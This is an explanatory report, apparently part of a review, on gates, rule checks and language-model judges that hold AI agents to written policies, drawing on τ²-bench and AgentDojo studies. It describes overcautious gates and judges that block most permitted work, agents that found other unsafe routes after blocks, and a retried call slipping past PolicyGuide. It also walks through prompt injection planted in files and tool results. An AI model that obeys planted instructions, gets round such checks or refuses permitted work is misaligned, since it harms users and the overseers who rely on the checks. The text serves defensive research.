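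Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. Her annual income is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. The software would use that average as her income for each fortnight she received benefits, although she earned nothing in those fortnights, and would calculate that she owed money.

Witt and colleagues report that the scheme raised hundreds of thousands of erroneous debts and led to a class action settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion. The judge, Bernard Murphy, called the scheme a "massive failure in public administration".

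Tests for gaps and conflicts would not have found this error, but anyone who worked out one case by hand, for a claimant with uneven income, and compared it with the software's result would easily have seen the difference.

### Tests for rules that cannot work

Organizations that want a gate for an AI agent increasingly use a language model to encode their policies. Yu and colleagues measured how often the model makes mistakes. Their system, NOMOS, turns a written policy into rules for tool calls in four steps:

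1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause. It chooses each rule's condition from a fixed list and names the tools that the rule should guard. It repeats the whole exercise five times.
3. A program tests every proposed rule, repairs or rejects the faulty ones, and keeps those that appear in a majority of the five attempts.
4. The program writes out the surviving rules, each with the original wording of its clause.

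In earlier trials, the model could word conditions freely, and some of its rules made the serious mistake of blocking exactly the case that the policy permitted. This stopped when the model could only choose from a fixed list of conditions under which to block a call.

For the tests in step 3, the program needs only the proposed rule, a list of the agent's tools with their inputs, and two tables. One table records which tools can satisfy each condition, and the other records which inputs each condition reads. The tests look for these faults:

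- A rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it. A retail policy required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it, so no conversation could ever proceed. The program removes those two tools from the rule.
- A rule demands confirmation for harmless steps. In the airline's rules, the agent would have needed the customer's approval just to check a flight's status. The program limits such rules to tools that change data.
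- A condition reads an input that the tool doesn't have. For example, a rule about the recipient of a payment makes no sense for a tool with no recipient field. The program detaches the rule from that tool.
- Nothing can ever satisfy the condition. The model proposed an authentication rule for the airline's agent, which has no authentication tool. The program rejects the rule.
- A rule applies to "all tools" when its condition suits only some, and the program cannot work out which. It rejects the rule.

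The program also looks for pairs of rules that demand contradictory things of the same tool. The model proposed 79 rules for the airline and 53 for the retailer. The faults were distributed as follows:

| Fault | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Demands confirmation for harmless steps | 5 | 0 |
| Reads a missing input | 8 | 1 |
| Has a condition nothing can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
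| Applies to all tools without justification | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |

After the tests, the vote and the removal of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained, and all of them could work. The researchers also generated another set of proposals with the tests switched off. In that set, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could never work.

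The tests were still needed when the researchers repeated the airline translation with a frontier model instead of the original small one. Six of the 91 rules the frontier model proposed read a missing input. Another required authentication for all 14 of the airline's tools, which would have blocked every action the agent could take.

The tests mostly examine rules one at a time, so they can miss a deadlock between two. Suppose one hospital rule forbids the agent to look up a patient before logging the request, and another forbids it to log the request before looking up the patient. Each rule is fine by itself, but together they stop all work. Yu and colleagues built a pair like this, and NOMOS accepted it. The tests also cannot find a clause the model skipped. The model proposed rules from only six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the twelve sections of the retail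 policy.

### Replaying recorded conversations

A rule can pass all these tests and still have the wrong meaning. A telephone company's policy required its agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a rule against sending a payment request while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

NOMOS looks for such mistakes by replaying recorded conversations in which an agent completed its task without a gate. For each combination of a rule and a tool, it counts how many of the agent's calls the rule would have refused. A good rule should rarely interfere with successful work, so NOMOS flags any combination in which the rule would have refused at least 90% of the calls.

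The faulty rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The model had also attached the same condition to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where the condition refused none of 44 calls. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend detaching a faulty rule from one tool at a time, because deleting it entirely could remove useful protection.

The replay flagged nothing in the airline and retail rules, but one airline rule was wrong. The policy forbade changes to basic economy flights, and the model encoded this as a ban on every use of the tool that updates a booking's flights. The policy allows customers to upgrade their cabin on the same flights, but this requires the same tool, so the rule blocked it too. These upgrades made up too small a share of the calls to trigger the flag. The researchers' handwritten reference rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets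 did not reveal it. They found it by checking individual refusals against the full policy.

Replaying successful work is also unlikely to catch a rule that blocks too little. In another test, Yu and colleagues wrote a policy under which a travel assistant could create a calendar event only if the user had requested its title and participants. The encoded rule checked only that the user had asked for some change, so the user's request to send an email let an attacker's event through.

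### Tracing clauses and translating rules back

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) use a different procedure to look directly for missing clauses and changed meanings. Their paper, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, presents FORGE, which monitors agents at runtime using rules written in the logic language Datalog. A language model can translate a written policy into these rules, and the researchers check the translation in four ways.

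The policy is first split into numbered requirements, each with a single condition. Every coded rule must cite the number of the requirement it came from. A program then checks that each requirement has at least one rule and that each rule cites a requirement. This finds requirements that have no rule and rules that have no source, but it doesn't detect a rule that cites the right requirement and misstates it.

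A language model that has not read the original requirement translates each rule back into English. Comparing this translation with the requirement can reveal misstatements. For clause D, the faulty rule at the start of this section might be translated as "do not send documents unless the patient has signed a consent form", which does not mention withdrawal. A model that had read clause D might describe what the rule was supposed to mean and miss the omission.

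The procedure also uses recordings to check assumptions about the system, such as what a data field is called or which participant sends messages labeled "user". A rule that uses the wrong name may never apply, and the software won't report an error.

Finally, a language model reads the written policy and a recorded conversation, and judges whether each of the agent's proposed actions complies. The researchers revise the rules until the rules agree with the model's judgment on every recorded action or until someone establishes that the judgment was wrong. The same model also translates the policy, so if it misreads the policy the same way in both tasks, the rules and the judgment would still agree.

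Palumbo and colleagues ran the procedure five times on the airline policy and tested each set of rules on three new tasks, with five attempts per task. Two of the five sets did as well as a hand-written policy, with 15 successes out of 15. The worst had 10. Seven of the eight failures across all five sets were refusals of a cancellation that the policy allowed. Under the policy, a customer may cancel if the following condition is true:

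Business ∨ Within24Hours ∨ AirlineCancelled ∨ (Insured ∧ CoveredReason)

An accepted reason, such as illness, matters only if the customer relies on travel insurance. The main fault in the translated rules was that they required an accepted reason for every cancellation. Under those rules, a business-class customer who had changed her mind could not have cancelled.

The judge had not exposed this mistake because the recordings contained only three attempted cancellations, and it considered all three violations. A rule against every cancellation would have agreed with it. Test cases should therefore include actions that each clause permits as well as actions it forbids. A condition like the one above needs at least one permitted case for each of its four alternatives.

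### Comparing restrictions with a complete policy

The strongest check compares an encoding with an already trusted formal policy. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) did this for five public access-control policies, each with both formal rules and an English description. One author used only the English to write restrictions for a gate that would refuse certain requests unconditionally. A program then checked every possible request for any that the formal policy granted but a restriction would refuse.

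The researchers focused on sentences that explicitly state a restriction, such as "only members of the sales department can view invoices". Of the author's 23 restrictions based on such sentences, 16 wrongly refused at least one request. Three language models, working separately and without access to the formal rules, wrote 109 more, and 63 of those were wrong.

Most of the errors occurred because a gate applied the word "only" to everybody without taking account of the surrounding rules. The sentence about invoices is in one part of the policy, and another part lets auditors read invoices too. Some other rule allowed 97% of the wrongly refused requests that the researchers could trace. The hospital could easily make this mistake if its office manual said that only records clerks send patient files, while the emergency department's manual let a doctor send a file to another hospital at night.

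Enforcing these restrictions without checking them first would have blocked between 16% and 78% of the requests that a policy grants, depending on the policy and on who wrote the restrictions. The people affected might have assumed that the refusals were deliberate precautions. Limiting each faulty restriction to the organization named in its section heading would have repaired only 11 of 79, because most conflicts were between rules in different subsections.

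Another 12 restrictions from the language models applied to no request. One sentence restricted what "registered private receivers" could do, but all 16 private receivers in the data were unregistered. Such a restriction never wrongly refuses a request, so it passes the first test even though it has no effect. The researchers therefore also require each restriction to cover at least one request.

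Both tests were exhaustive and took about a tenth of a second for all five policies. Checking a random sample would have been much weaker. If a restriction wrongly refuses 400 of 600,000 possible requests, a sample of 1,000 has about an even chance of missing all 400.

These error rates may not apply to other organizations, since only two of the five policies contained explicit restrictions. The method requires a complete formal policy to compare against, and it treats that policy as correct. If the formal rules wrongly let auditors read invoices, the program would reject an accurate restriction on that access. The program also cannot detect a restriction that someone forgot to write.

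### Which mistakes each check can find

Each check can rule out some mistakes and not others. The table lists five that a programmer or a language model could make when encoding clause D:

| Mistake | Check that could find it |
|---|---|
| No rule represents the clause | Clause tracing |
| Until consent is on file, the rule blocks every tool, including the one that records consent | Test for self-blocking rules |
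| The rule requires a consent form but ignores withdrawals | Back-translation |
| The rule blocks most letters to patients who never withdrew | Replay, if the recordings include such letters |
| The rule applies from the day the patient posts her withdrawal, but the law applies from the day the hospital knows of it | A lawyer's reading of the regulation |

The structural tests prove that a rule is free of particular faults, and clause tracing proves that each numbered requirement has a rule attached, but neither proves that the rule has the right meaning. Back-translation gives evidence about meaning, but not proof, because a language model can misdescribe a rule. A replay gives exact results, but only for the recorded calls.

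All the automatic checks could miss the last mistake in the table, because the rule matches the hospital's own wording of clause D. A person has to notice that this wording leaves out a detail of the law.

If the hospital already has a formal policy that it trusts, it can compare the new rules with that policy for every possible request. Otherwise, it could have two teams encode the clause separately, using an agreed list of terms, and then use a solver to find cases where the two versions give different answers. A lawyer would decide those cases, and the hospital could keep them as tests for later versions. This method would miss a mistake that both teams made, as with the airline's cabin upgrades, so the lawyer should also work through some cases where the two versions give the same answer.

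## Whether a language model can judge the clauses that code cannot express

The hospital cannot encode clauses like G, which lets its agent disclose only the minimum necessary. It could use a second language model to apply them. Before the agent sends a record, this model would check the proposed disclosure against the clause and the insurer's request, then allow or refuse the disclosure. Researchers call a model in this role a judge or a verifier.

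Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, favor using a language model as the judge. Because code can run predictably and still misstate the policy it came from, they give the model the policy's original wording and the whole conversation each time it decides. Yu and colleagues, who built the NOMOS gate, found that a judge made so many factual mistakes that they count this as an argument for fixed code. Kang and colleagues describe their own verifier as a safeguard that makes compliance more likely but does not guarantee it.

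### Misses against false blocks

A judge can give each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100, and the gate then blocks every action that scores at or above some threshold. Suppose the hospital tests a judge on ten disclosures. The five excessive ones score 30, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and the five proper ones score 5, 10, 20, 40 and 65. The threshold determines which errors the gate makes:

| Threshold | Excessive disclosures missed | Proper disclosures blocked |
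|---|---|---|
| 75 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 50 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 25 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Ray uses the term "frontier" for the lowest possible rate of false blocks at each rate of misses. The frontier depends on the information available. If the gate receives only the judge's score, no further processing of that score can improve on the score's frontier. A better model might extract a better score from the same text, but even a perfect model can use only what the text contains. If the insurer's request doesn't state a purpose, no judge can work out what that purpose requires.

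The threshold should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose an excessive disclosure does 20 times as much harm as a needless refusal, and p is the probability that a disclosure is excessive. Blocking is worthwhile when 20p is at least 1 − p, or p is at least 1/21 (about 5%). The hospital should then block many disclosures that are probably fine. This calculation assumes that the agent stops after a refusal, but it may try something else.

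### How errors add up over a task

An agent may take many steps to finish one task, and the judge can miss a violation at any of them. If q is the share of steps that are violations, b is the share of violations the judge misses, and H is the number of steps, the probability of at least one missed violation is:

1 − (1 − qb)^H

If 5% of steps are violations (q), the judge misses 10% of violations (b), and a task has 20 steps (H), then each step has a 0.5% chance of being a missed violation. The chance that a task contains none is 0.995^20, or about 90.5%, so about 9.5% of tasks contain at least one. To bring that below 1%, the judge could miss only about 1% of violations.

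The formula treats the steps as independent, and Ray shows why a gate can break that assumption. Two agents could behave identically without a gate, and their actions could get identical scores from the judge, but after a refusal one might stop while the other proposes a new violation. Tests without a gate could not distinguish them, so the hospital has to test the agent and the gate together.

### Setting the threshold from known violations

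The hospital could choose the threshold with a procedure called conformal calibration, which Ray applies to judges:

1. Collect n actions that are known to be violations, and have the judge score them.
2. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, t.
3. Multiply n + 1 by t, round down to a whole number k, and use the k-th lowest score as the threshold.

With 99 known violations and t = 5%, k is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. If new violations resemble the old ones, the chance of missing one is at most 5%, averaged over possible calibration samples. With fewer than 19 violations, k is 0, so there is no score to use as a threshold, and the only way to keep the guarantee is to block everything.

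Ray tested 23 judges this way on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in material that the agent reads. Of these instructions, 97 came from users and 35 from attackers. Each test used about half of the attackers' instructions for calibration. That was too few for the 5% setting, so every judge blocked everything, as even a perfect judge would have. Longer tasks need more examples. To keep the risk below 5% over 20 steps, the procedure allows a miss rate of only 0.25% per step, which requires at least 399 known violations.

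At the 10% setting, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 missed about 1% of the attackers' instructions but blocked 78% of the users' instructions. No other judge was clearly better at telling the two kinds of instruction apart, and larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones. The judges included several sizes of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, GPT-4o-mini, Command A, Nova Pro, Mistral Large 3, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All came out in 2025 or earlier, so the error rates may not apply to the models a hospital would use today.

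The test was also harder than the hospital's task in one respect, because the judges read single instructions without the events that led to them, and the prompt asked about safety, privacy and similar policies in general without supplying one. Some of the attackers' instructions look harmless to a reader who doesn't know their source. In another of Ray's tests, the judges did learn the source, but the larger of two models used this information far more often than the smaller. Each of 123 pairs contained the same tool call and the same instruction, which came from a trusted user in one version and from untrusted material in the other. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters gave the untrusted version the higher risk score in 116 pairs. The version with 3 billion did so in only 15 and gave both the same score in the other 108.

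A product's label does not reliably indicate this ability. Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained to detect harmful content, caught 54% of the attackers' instructions and wrongly blocked 10% of the users' instructions.

### What happened when the gate ran with an agent

Ray then ran a Qwen2.5 agent with 7 billion parameters through 949 simulated tasks under attack, first without a gate and then with each of two judges:

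| Judge | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |

The smaller judge prevented most attacks by blocking most of the agent's work. In one group of 560 tasks, no attack had succeeded even without a gate, but this judge still blocked 85% of the calls and cut the share of completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge's reduction in attacks could have been due to chance. The two judges used different thresholds, so the table doesn't show that smaller models make safer gates.

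A gate can also cause an attack to succeed. In a paired rerun of 389 tasks with the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate. Another 5 succeeded only with it, because a refusal changed what the agent did next. These were small models, and a stronger judge might block far fewer harmless calls. But evaluating any judge requires its rate of false blocks as well as its miss rate.

### Model verifiers and fixed guard code

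PolicyGuard's verifier reads the written policy and the conversation, both of which Ray's static test left out. It runs when the agent proposes a tool call that would change data, and it also reads a checklist that a language model wrote for that tool beforehand. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then allows or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it also tells the agent what is missing, for example that the agent has not yet offered the customer travel insurance.

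Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuard with ToolGuard, which turns a policy into fixed Python checks. They used 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, a public test with simulated customers, and counted a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts. The verifier was always the same model as the agent.

| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
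| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

In every attempt, all three agents with PolicyGuard correctly handled the 24 tasks that called for a refusal. The other 26 tasks required the agent to make a permitted change. GPT 5.4 solved only 5 of these with PolicyGuard, the same number as without it, so all of GPT 5.4's improvement came from refusals. ToolGuard did more harm on these tasks, cutting Claude's score from 13 to 5. Depending on the agent, ToolGuard blocked 71% to 79% of attempts to change data, while PolicyGuard blocked 37% to 58%.

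Much of PolicyGuard's advantage comes from reading the conversation. The researchers count 29 of the 43 airline requirements as depending on what somebody said or what an earlier tool call returned. Suppose only half of all identical booking calls follow a customer's confirmation. A guard that reads only the call must treat them all alike, so it gets half of them wrong, however sophisticated it is. When Kang and colleagues hid the conversation from a version of their verifier that had no checklist, the agent completed none of its 104 attempts at tasks that required a change. With the conversation restored, it completed 26% of its attempts.

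The comparison therefore varies both the kind of checker and the information it receives. The ToolGuard checks in this test could not read the conversation, but fixed code can track a conversation. NOMOS, for instance, records whether the user has confirmed a change. A fairer test of judgment would give both checkers the same information.

The same team's *PolicyGuide* deals with steps that a check on data changes comes too late to correct. A phone company's troubleshooting policy may require the agent to diagnose a fault, give an instruction and check the result, in that order, without changing any data itself. PolicyGuide turns the policy into a flowchart beforehand. After each customer message, the verifier works out how far the conversation has got and tells the agent the next step. With GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, the share of tasks solved in all four attempts was:

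| Policy | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46% | 58% | 62% |
| Retail | 60% | 61% | 61% |
| Telephone company | 19% | 20% | 61% |

The flowchart accounts for much of the result in the last row. On 40 of the telephone tasks, the system solved 67.5% when the verifier had the flowchart and 35% when it had the policy text instead. The model did better when another model call had already worked out the order of the steps.

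PolicyGuide is also weaker as a gate than these scores suggest. The tested version intercepts only the first unauthorized data change after each customer message. If the agent ignores the advice and immediately repeats the call, the call goes through. A hospital that needs to prevent a disclosure would have to keep the block in place when the agent retries.

Most requirements in these tests are procedural, such as getting a customer's agreement to a price. A judge needs to understand language to check them, but the company has already decided what counts as compliance. Kang and colleagues say that clinical and legal policies would need separate validation.

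### Thirty factual errors in 77 disagreements

Yu and colleagues used a judge to check their own measurements. They had written a program that replays recorded conversations and flags violations of airline and retail policies. They drew a sample of 160 calls that changed data, including 60 that the program had flagged, and gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the conversation before each call and the clauses that the program covered. The judge returned 159 verdicts and disagreed with the program on 77 of them. The researchers then compared each disagreement with the records:

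| Explanation | Disagreements |
|---|---|
| The judge was wrong about a fact in the record | 30 |
| The two applied different readings of the policy | 43 |
| The program missed a violation | 3 |
| Unresolved | 1 |

The judge refused seven cabin changes because it could not verify whether the customer had already flown part of the trip, although none of the flights had departed. It ruled that four 23-hour-old bookings were too old to cancel under a 24-hour rule. It also approved six baggage charges that the agent had miscalculated.

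These errors are a good reason not to let a judge do arithmetic or compare dates. They are weaker evidence about clause G, because code could have decided all 30 correctly. Flagged calls may also be much less common in ordinary traffic than in this sample, so 30 errors in 159 verdicts does not estimate the judge's error rate in daily use.

The 43 differences in reading are closer to the hospital's problem. In 24 of them, the agent had announced several changes and the customer had answered "yes" once. The program required a separate confirmation for each change, while the judge accepted one for all of them. It is up to the company to decide which reading is right, and code can then apply that decision.

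The judge was still useful for finding mistakes in code. The three violations that the program had missed led the researchers to add two rules. In a separate check of calls that the NOMOS gate would have refused, the judge's objections drew attention to the mistaken ban on cabin upgrades, which a comparison with handwritten rules had missed. A judge that is often wrong can help find such mistakes if someone checks its objections against the record.

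Yu and colleagues also built their own version of PolicyGuard and ran it in place of their gate on the airline tasks. Task success did not differ significantly between the two. The verifier made 347 additional model calls over 250 simulated conversations and raised their average length from 21 seconds to 37. When the verifier was a smaller model running on the researchers' own computers, the agent solved 16% of tasks in all five attempts, compared with 32% with the gate. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside AI company could face the same loss of quality if it used a smaller local model as the verifier.

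Anyone whose words reach a language model judge can try to manipulate it. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that two runtime defenses gave agents only limited protection against manipulative users.

### Pairing an exact clause with a standard

*Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) proposes using both code and a judge on the same clause. In its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), contracts between the people and companies responsible for AI agents govern what the agents do. A drafter can write an obligation in ordinary language, including a standard such as "reasonable", and attach an exact clause that a program enforces. The exact clause doesn't have to express the standard's whole meaning. In the paper's example, an agent must act "as a good agent". The exact clause requires it to call home five times a day for instructions on how many movie tickets to buy,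 and to buy none if nobody answers.

The parties may also name a "semantic evaluator" to assess each act against the standard before it happens. This can be a person, a particular model or a combination. For clause G, the exact clause could be the hospital's list of fields for insurers, and a model could judge whether a disclosure on the list is more than this insurer needs:

| Exact clause | Model's assessment | Result |
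|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Either | Refuse |
| Allows | Meets the standard | Allow |
| Allows | Conflicts with the standard | Send to a responsible person |

Under this scheme, a model can never turn a refusal into permission. If it fails to flag an excessive disclosure, the hospital is no worse off than with the list alone, and if it flags a proper one, a person can still approve it. The scheme does not help when the list wrongly refuses a disclosure. The system records each assessment with the model's version and a fingerprint of what the model read, so someone can review it later. By default, the ordinary wording prevails in any dispute about the parties' rights.

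Whether the pairing saves work depends on how many proper disclosures the model objects to at a given miss rate. The hospital's list covers 900 routine disclosures a month, of which about 18 include a field the insurer didn't need. A model that missed 10% of those and wrongly objected to 10% of the rest would catch about 16 and send a reviewer about 104 cases. At 20 minutes each, those would take 35 hours to review, compared with 300 hours for all 900. But if the model objected to 78% of proper disclosures, as Gemma 2 did to users' instructions in Ray's test, the reviewer would have about 700 cases and the hospital would save little time.

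An escalation system can find the right clause but fail to determine how it applies. In *Can Semantic Geometry Teach an AI Judgement?*, Nguy (2026) tested software that compared actions with policies by numerical measures of text similarity, without a language model as judge. In the final test, the software found every policy that applied but sent all 2,304 actions for human review, including those it should have allowed.

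AULA also limits the model to the fields that the clause specifies, to protect business information. The drafters would have to include the purpose of the request and any relevant messages among those fields, or the model would lack the facts it needs. The proposal has not been tested, and *Law at the Speed of AI* lists empirical validation among its open questions.

### What would settle the question

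None of these experiments compared a model's answers with lawyers' answers when applying a legal standard such as "minimum necessary". A study could do this using real requests for records, with the patients' names removed. Several privacy lawyers would decide each case separately, using the same documents as the model. Their disagreements matter as much as their majority view, because if two lawyers agree on only 85% of cases, a model that agrees with each of them on 84% is doing about as well as another lawyer would, whereas if they agree on 98%, the same model is making many mistakes.

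To show with 95% confidence that a judge misses fewer than 1% of excessive disclosures, the study would have to test it on about 300 of them without a single miss. If only 2% of real disclosures are excessive, finding 300 would mean collecting about 15,000, so researchers would probably have to create some by altering proper disclosures. They should choose the judge's threshold on one set of cases and report the rates of missed violations and false alarms on another.

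They should then repeat the test with current models and with the agent running, since refusals change what the agent does next. They should also test the hospital's current review process on the same cases. A clerk who handles hundreds of requests a week also misses some excessive disclosures and refuses some proper ones. The hospital needs to know how often she makes each error before it can decide whether the model is good enough to replace her or should only choose which cases she reads.

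## What checks on AI agents have achieved, and how to assign clauses to them

Most of the evidence about checks on agents comes from two public tests. τ²-bench measures whether an agent follows a company's written policy while it serves customers. AgentDojo measures whether an agent can do its work when an attacker has planted instructions in the material it reads.

### How τ²-bench and AgentDojo work

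In τ²-bench, the agent works for an airline, a retailer or a telephone company. It receives the company's policy in ordinary English and a set of tools, some of which change the company's database. Another language model plays the customer. For example, the airline's policy lets customers add checked bags but not remove them, and requires a clear "yes" from the customer before any change. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the state a correct agent would have left. In 24 of the 50 airline tasks, the agent should refuse what the customer wants.

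The airline's tools execute any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports that 78% of one small agent's failures were silent, meaning that the database was wrong but no tool had returned an error. The agent completed 29.6% of the tasks on an average attempt, but only 8.0% of them on all five attempts.

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack. Combining them with attackers' goals gives 949 attack tests. In one, a user asks the agent to pay a December bill, but the bill file contains a message, written as if by the user, telling the agent to send money to another account first. The test records whether the attacker succeeded and whether the agent completed the user's task. AgentDojo has no written policy, so researchers who test a policy gate on it must write one themselves.

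### Gates on customer-service agents

Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates by hand for the airline. Before a tool changes the database, a gate reads the relevant record and checks one condition, such as whether the booking qualifies for cancellation. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the gates raised the share of completed tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same increase.

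The researchers also compared each refusal with a correct solution of the task. Their audit included a fifth gate that they had left out of the main test:

| Gate | Refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 (100%) |
| Basic economy tickets (not in the main test) | 18 | 15 (83%) |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 (78%) |
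| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 (5%) |

The cancellation gate produced most of the improvement. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents with the gates handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16, because the gate checks the booking, not the customer's claims. The baggage gate was nearly always wrong, although it was fixed code like the others.

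Similar gates did not help on eight retail tasks. The success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The retailer's tools already refuse many forbidden changes. The hospital should therefore find out which rules its payment and records software enforces before it pays anyone to write gates.

NOMOS, the gate built by Yu and colleagues, uses rules that a language model drafted and a program then checked for faults. They tested it with a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model as the agent:

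| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that changed data | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Calls that violated the policy | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

Violations fell sharply, but the count covers only part of each policy. Yu and colleagues counted violations with a separate set of handwritten rules, which encode 16 clauses for the airline and 11 for the retailer, so breaches of other clauses don't appear in the figures. When the researchers expanded the retail set from nine rules to 11, the measured violation rate with the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, because the gate had no rule for either added clause.

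These rates apply if every change needs its own "yes" from the customer. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent announced together, the airline's rate falls from 36.8% to 2.6% and the retailer's from 13.6% to 5.3%.

Much of the improvement on airline tasks may come from stopping bad changes, with little gain in completing good ones. An agent that never changed anything could in principle complete the 24 tasks that call for a refusal, or 48% of the total. The gated agent scored 47.6%. When Yu and colleagues applied the same rules to Llama 3.3, an older model with 70 billion parameters, its success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, but it made only 28 changes in 250 conversations, compared with 413 without the gate.

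This explanation is less plausible for stronger agents. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FORGE records which messages and tool results could have influenced each later action, even across several agents, and its rules can use this record. Averaged over the three models, it raised airline success from 74.7% to 81.5% and retail success from 86.3% to 87.4%. GPT-5.2 improved most on the airline tasks, while Gemini's score fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.0%. When FORGE blocked at least one action in a model's attempts at an airline task, success on that task rose by an average of 31 percentage points. The median decision took less than a millisecond.

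FORGE also enforced an approval rule in a multi-agent system that studies drug side effects. Agents needed a supervisor's approval before reading the US drug regulator's label data. They broke this rule 40 times in 15 runs when it was only in their prompts. With FORGE, they never broke it and still reached the correct answer in all 15 runs.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, also report zero forbidden calls on τ²-bench with a gate whose policy is written in Lean, the proof-checking language. Without the gate, agents based on five Qwen models executed at least 33. Any working gate would score zero on this measure, because the policy that blocks the calls also defines the violations. LeanGuard can also look for a similar call that keeps the user's intent and prove that the policy permits it, so a refusal need not end the task.

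Refusals can reduce task success when a gate has poor rules or too little information. ToolGuard uses a language model to turn a written policy into guard code for each tool, and the model rewrites the code until it passes generated tests. *PolicyGuide* reports that adding ToolGuard to a GPT 5.4 agent lowered its average success rate per attempt on the airline tasks from 64.0% to 57.5%. The rate rose from 86.5% to 96.9% on tasks where the agent should refuse, but fell from 43.3% to 21.2% on tasks where it should make a permitted change.

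The worst result comes from a study, described in the review by Dantas and colleagues, that tested agents on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. The review gives its lowest certainty rating to seven of its nine main findings, each based on only one or two studies. Even so, anyone buying a gate should ask for the share of tasks completed without a violation, since a low violation rate could mean the agent does very little.

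### Gates against planted instructions

Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each part of AgentDojo and had NOMOS turn it into three or four rules. The central rule lets the agent send, pay or share only if the user named the recipient. For payments, it also accepts anyone in the account's transaction history. Their results with the Gemma agent were:

| Setting | Successful attacks, no gate | Successful attacks, gate | Tasks completed without an attack, no gate | Tasks completed without an attack, gate |
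|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The loss on Slack occurs because the rule can't distinguish some legitimate requests from attacks. If a user asks the agent to summarize an article that Bob posted and send the summary to the team, the agent must open a link that the user never gave it, which is also what an attacker wants it to do. In banking, users usually name the payee or have paid the same payee before, so the rule rarely interferes.

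Some hostile instructions had an effect in banking despite the zero. In 8 of 288 tests, the agent responded to the attacker's message by paying somebody in the transaction history, which the policy allows. In travel, four of the five successful attacks only required the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its reply, and a gate on tool calls does not examine replies.

The system in *Progent* (2025) takes its rules from the user's request instead of a company policy. Before the agent starts, a language model can list the tools and inputs the task needs, and it can revise the list as results come in. Fixed code then checks each call. Yu and colleagues cite the developers' own results on AgentDojo, where handwritten rules reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to zero. With model-written rules, 1.0% of attacks succeeded, and the share of tasks completed fell from 79.4% to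 76.3%.

Progent did less well when Yu and colleagues ran the version with model-written rules on the banking tests, using their Gemma model. The attack success rate fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%. Of the 16 attacks that still succeeded, 12 involved a request to pay a bill. Such a request doesn't mention the payee's account, so rules based on it can't specify the right account. NOMOS blocked these attacks, but it also refused the legitimate payment if the account number appeared only in the bill. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also points out that hostile text in a tool's result may lead the model to relax Progent's rules.

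The choice of rule can matter more than the software that enforces it. Palumbo and colleagues ran two policies on FORGE with a GPT-4o agent. The strict policy forbids any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted material. The more precise policy checks whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from. Both reduced the attack success rate from 14.1% to below 1%. But the agent completed only 33.2% of ordinary tasks under the strict policy and 62.5% under the precise one, compared with 83.7% without either policy.

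### Checking an agent's workflow before it runs

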